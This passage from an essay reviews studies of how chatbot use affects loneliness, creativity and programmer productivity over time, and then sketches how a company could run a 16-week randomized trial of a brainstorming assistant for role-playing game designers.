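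On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end of the study but socialised slightly less. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because all nine groups used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who lost a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and then turned to the chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern.

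Random assignment allows a fair comparison between voice and text, but the reported analysis weakens it. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. However, the type of chatbot changed how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day by text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. At six minutes a day, the adjusted analysis therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. The effects were also tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

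Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, but only 439 replied to a second survey about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results to match. The correction relies on assumptions about why people left that are hard to check when 63% are missing. The study also had no random assignment, so its finding that sustained use predicts lower well-being could partly reflect the kind of people who keep using such a service.

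### Creativity after the help stops

A model that supplies good ideas could still leave its users worse at coming up with their own. To test this, researchers give people AI help, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with 1,100 people. In one, 460 people listed unusual uses for three everyday objects, with two minutes for each. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for another object without help. The ideas of people who had seen strategies were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. The ideas of people who had seen GPT-4o's ideas were not significantly less original than those of the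 group that never had help.

In the other experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". The share of puzzles people later solved unaided was 10.6 percentage points lower (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6) among those who had received hints from GPT-4o than among those who had worked alone throughout.

Coaching did more harm than one might expect, but each experiment lasted only 10 to 12 minutes. Participants may still have been trying to apply a strategy they had just read. Applying it takes time and could become easier with practice, so the results are poor evidence about what happens after a month.

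Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. On the first day, 61 students did creative tasks without AI. For the next five days, 31 of them, chosen at random, used ChatGPT for similar tasks while the other 30 worked alone. Everyone then worked unaided on day 7 and day 30. These are the average novelty scores for listing uses of an object, added up over all of a student's ideas:

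| Day | ChatGPT group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody has ChatGPT) | 8.78 | 7.50 |
| 6 (one group has ChatGPT) | 39.84 | 14.80 |
| 7 (nobody has ChatGPT) | 17.60 | 13.02 |

Most of the benefit disappeared once people worked without ChatGPT. The paper reports that all of it did, but the 4.6-point gap on day 7 has a 95% interval from about zero to 9, so a small lasting gain is as plausible as none. The day 30 results are unclear because the text reports no difference in novelty, while one table shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users and another shows nearly equal averages.

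The ideas of students who had used ChatGPT also became more alike. On day 1, the average similarity between answers was about the same in both groups, at 0.35 and 0.36. On day 30, it was 0.39 for former ChatGPT users and 0.33 for the others. If this holds up, using ChatGPT can narrow the range of a group's ideas even after everyone has stopped using it. But the day-30 result comes from a single task, thinking of uses for a sponge.

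Larger experiments have found harm in other kinds of work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports on 1,222 people who did mathematics or reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people did worse on their own and gave up sooner than those who had worked without one from the start. The paper cautions that this may not apply to all tasks. It also cites a study of high school students in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered their later scores without it, though by less when the model worked as a tutor. The effect on ability may therefore depend on how the assistant helps.

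### Programmers who thought they were faster

Users can be wrong about whether an assistant helps them, although asking them is much easier than following them for months. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

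A developer who says AI saved an hour is comparing the time the work took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Someone who says a chatbot helped her invent a better game is also guessing what she would have invented without it, and she has no simple measure, like time, of how good a game is.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers even these estimates unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that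 would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR still uses surveys, which it described in May 2026 as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence (METR, 2026). It said that people struggle with complicated questions about quantities, but that surveys are cheap and can cover topics that are otherwise hard to study.

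### Few studies of brainstorming over time

Few studies have followed researchers, writers or teams for weeks as they brainstorm with models. Most tests of brainstorming tools are short. In *LitPivot* (2026), 17 researchers each developed one idea with a new tool and one with a simpler version of it. In *ResearchCube* (2026), 11 researchers did one task each.

The longer studies are small and mostly concern tasks other than generating ideas or open-ended conversation. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) followed 12 people for three weeks as they used an AI system to write about science for the public. They needed about four sessions, or a week and a half, to get used to it, and afterwards rated it 12.1% more useful than before. A one-session test may therefore measure people who are still learning the tool. In *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis* (2026), eight researchers spent a week with a tool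 for checking literature. *Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025) describes monthly interviews with 14 students on a creative media course. Interviews can reveal how people's views change, but these groups are too small for a useful estimate of whether AI improved their work.

### A study of a brainstorming assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its brainstorming assistant helps people create role-playing games. It could run a study like this:

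| Weeks | What participants do |
|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | Describe a game they want to make, and do a short idea task without AI |
| 1 to 12 | Work on the game, with or without the assistant |
| 12 | Report whether they have played it, and pass a short form to the other players |
| 16 | Do a new idea task without AI, under supervision |

At the start of week 1, the company assigns people to the two groups at random, separately for beginners and experienced designers. The comparison group uses whatever tools it normally would, including other chatbots. This lowers the risk that people will refuse to take part, as METR's developers did, and shows whether the assistant is better than what people already have. Everyone describes their game before learning their group, so nobody can save a favourite project for the assistant.

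The company logs each conversation, the model version, and the ideas the user saves. Both groups keep a dated list of their ideas and answer a short weekly survey about the tools they used. Users also rate each conversation when it ends, so the company can later check whether high ratings predicted good games.

The main outcome is whether, by week 12, the designer has played the game with at least three other people, most of whom would play it again. These players don't know which group the designer was in. The company registers this definition before the study starts.

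To find the number of users, the company has to guess the success rates. If it expects p₁ = 30% in the comparison group and hopes for p₂ = 40% with the assistant, the number needed in each group is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which comes to 353. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% level. If 15% of people drop out, the company needs to recruit about 830 in total.

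The study also has to find out what happened to the people who leave. Suppose 15% of each group drops out, and the success rates among those who stay are 40% with the assistant and 30% in the comparison group, as hoped. In the worst case, every dropout from the assistant group failed and every dropout from the comparison group succeeded. The true rates would then be 34% and 40.5%, so the assistant would have done harm. With only 3% missing, as in the Kenyan trial, the assistant would still be almost 7 points ahead in the worst case.

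Experts rate the ideas from weeks 0, 12 and 16 together at the end, in random order and without knowing their source. If they rated each set as it arrived, a change in their standards could look like a change in the ideas. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of ten, which could be chance, but individual scores moved so much that only a change of about 4.4 points in one person's score would clearly exceed the noise. Zhang and colleagues had also tuned a system for selecting ideas to the first ratings. Its later picks seemed better until they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score. A company that wants early results could include a repeated idea in every batch and make the same correction.

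The company should call the assistant a success only if it raises the share of games that people played and liked, and if users' unaided ideas in week 16 are not clearly worse than the comparison group's. For example, it could require the 95% interval for the unaided scores to rule out a loss of more than 0.2 standard deviations. With 353 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small enough for this test. If games improve but unaided ideas get worse, the company should report both results instead of averaging them, because a user might accept that trade for a hobby but not for her profession.

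This study could still miss a split like the one in Kenya. The margin of error for the difference in effect between beginners and experienced designers is twice that for the overall effect. To detect a 10-point difference in effect between the two groups, the company would need about four times as many people, or some 3,300.

### Old models, high costs and unclear causes

A company may replace its model before a 16-week study ends. The METR participant warned that citing the first trial three months later would be a mistake, and METR's second trial supports this. The company could keep the old model running for participants, but then the results would apply to a product it no longer sells. It could instead give participants the same updates as customers and record which version each person used.

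A long study can also make later short ones more informative. If the number of ideas a user saves in the first week predicts whether she plays the game by week 12, the company can use that number to compare new models quickly. It would need to recheck this link periodically, since a model could learn to get people to save ideas they never use. Some findings may also hold for newer models. Owners may still struggle to choose from two dozen suggestions, although a better model might make fewer bad ones or help them choose.

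Cost is a weaker objection for companies with many users, because they can run a trial inside the product. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba with 5,940 customer service workers. It had a four-week baseline and a four-week test, in which the workers handled about 2.56 million chats and received 390,000 customer ratings. Alibaba's systems would have handled these chats anyway. The role-playing study is harder to run this way because the game happens outside the product. At $100 each, 830 participants would cost $83,000 before staff and expert ratings, which is less than Si and colleagues paid to have 43 research ideas carried out.

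It is also hard to tell how much one conversation contributed to a game that took 12 weeks to make and had many other influences. Researchers can test whether access to the assistant helps by assigning it at random, because friends, books and luck should then affect both groups about equally. To learn which advice mattered, they have to trace it. Otis and colleagues checked whether words from the adviser's replies turned up when owners described changes to their business. Those words turned up 2.8 percentage points more often than other words, after allowing for the words in the owners' questions, compared with a base rate of about 0.2%. This suggests that owners acted on the advice, though a poultry farmer who asks about sick hens may be told to vaccinate her flock when she already planned to.

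*Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teams, traced ideas from early drafts to the final submission. It counted an idea as coming from AI if it matched the assistant's earlier output. In the role-playing study, dated lists would make such matching more reliable, because an idea that the designer wrote down on Monday can't have come from a conversation on Tuesday.

The company could also have the assistant ask questions before offering ideas in a random half of conversations, then compare how many ideas from each half ended up in a finished game. A good question in one conversation can still help the designer in her next, which would make the difference between the two halves look smaller than it is. The result would also be an average over thousands of conversations. It wouldn't show how much any single conversation helped, because nobody can observe what the designer would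 have made without it.
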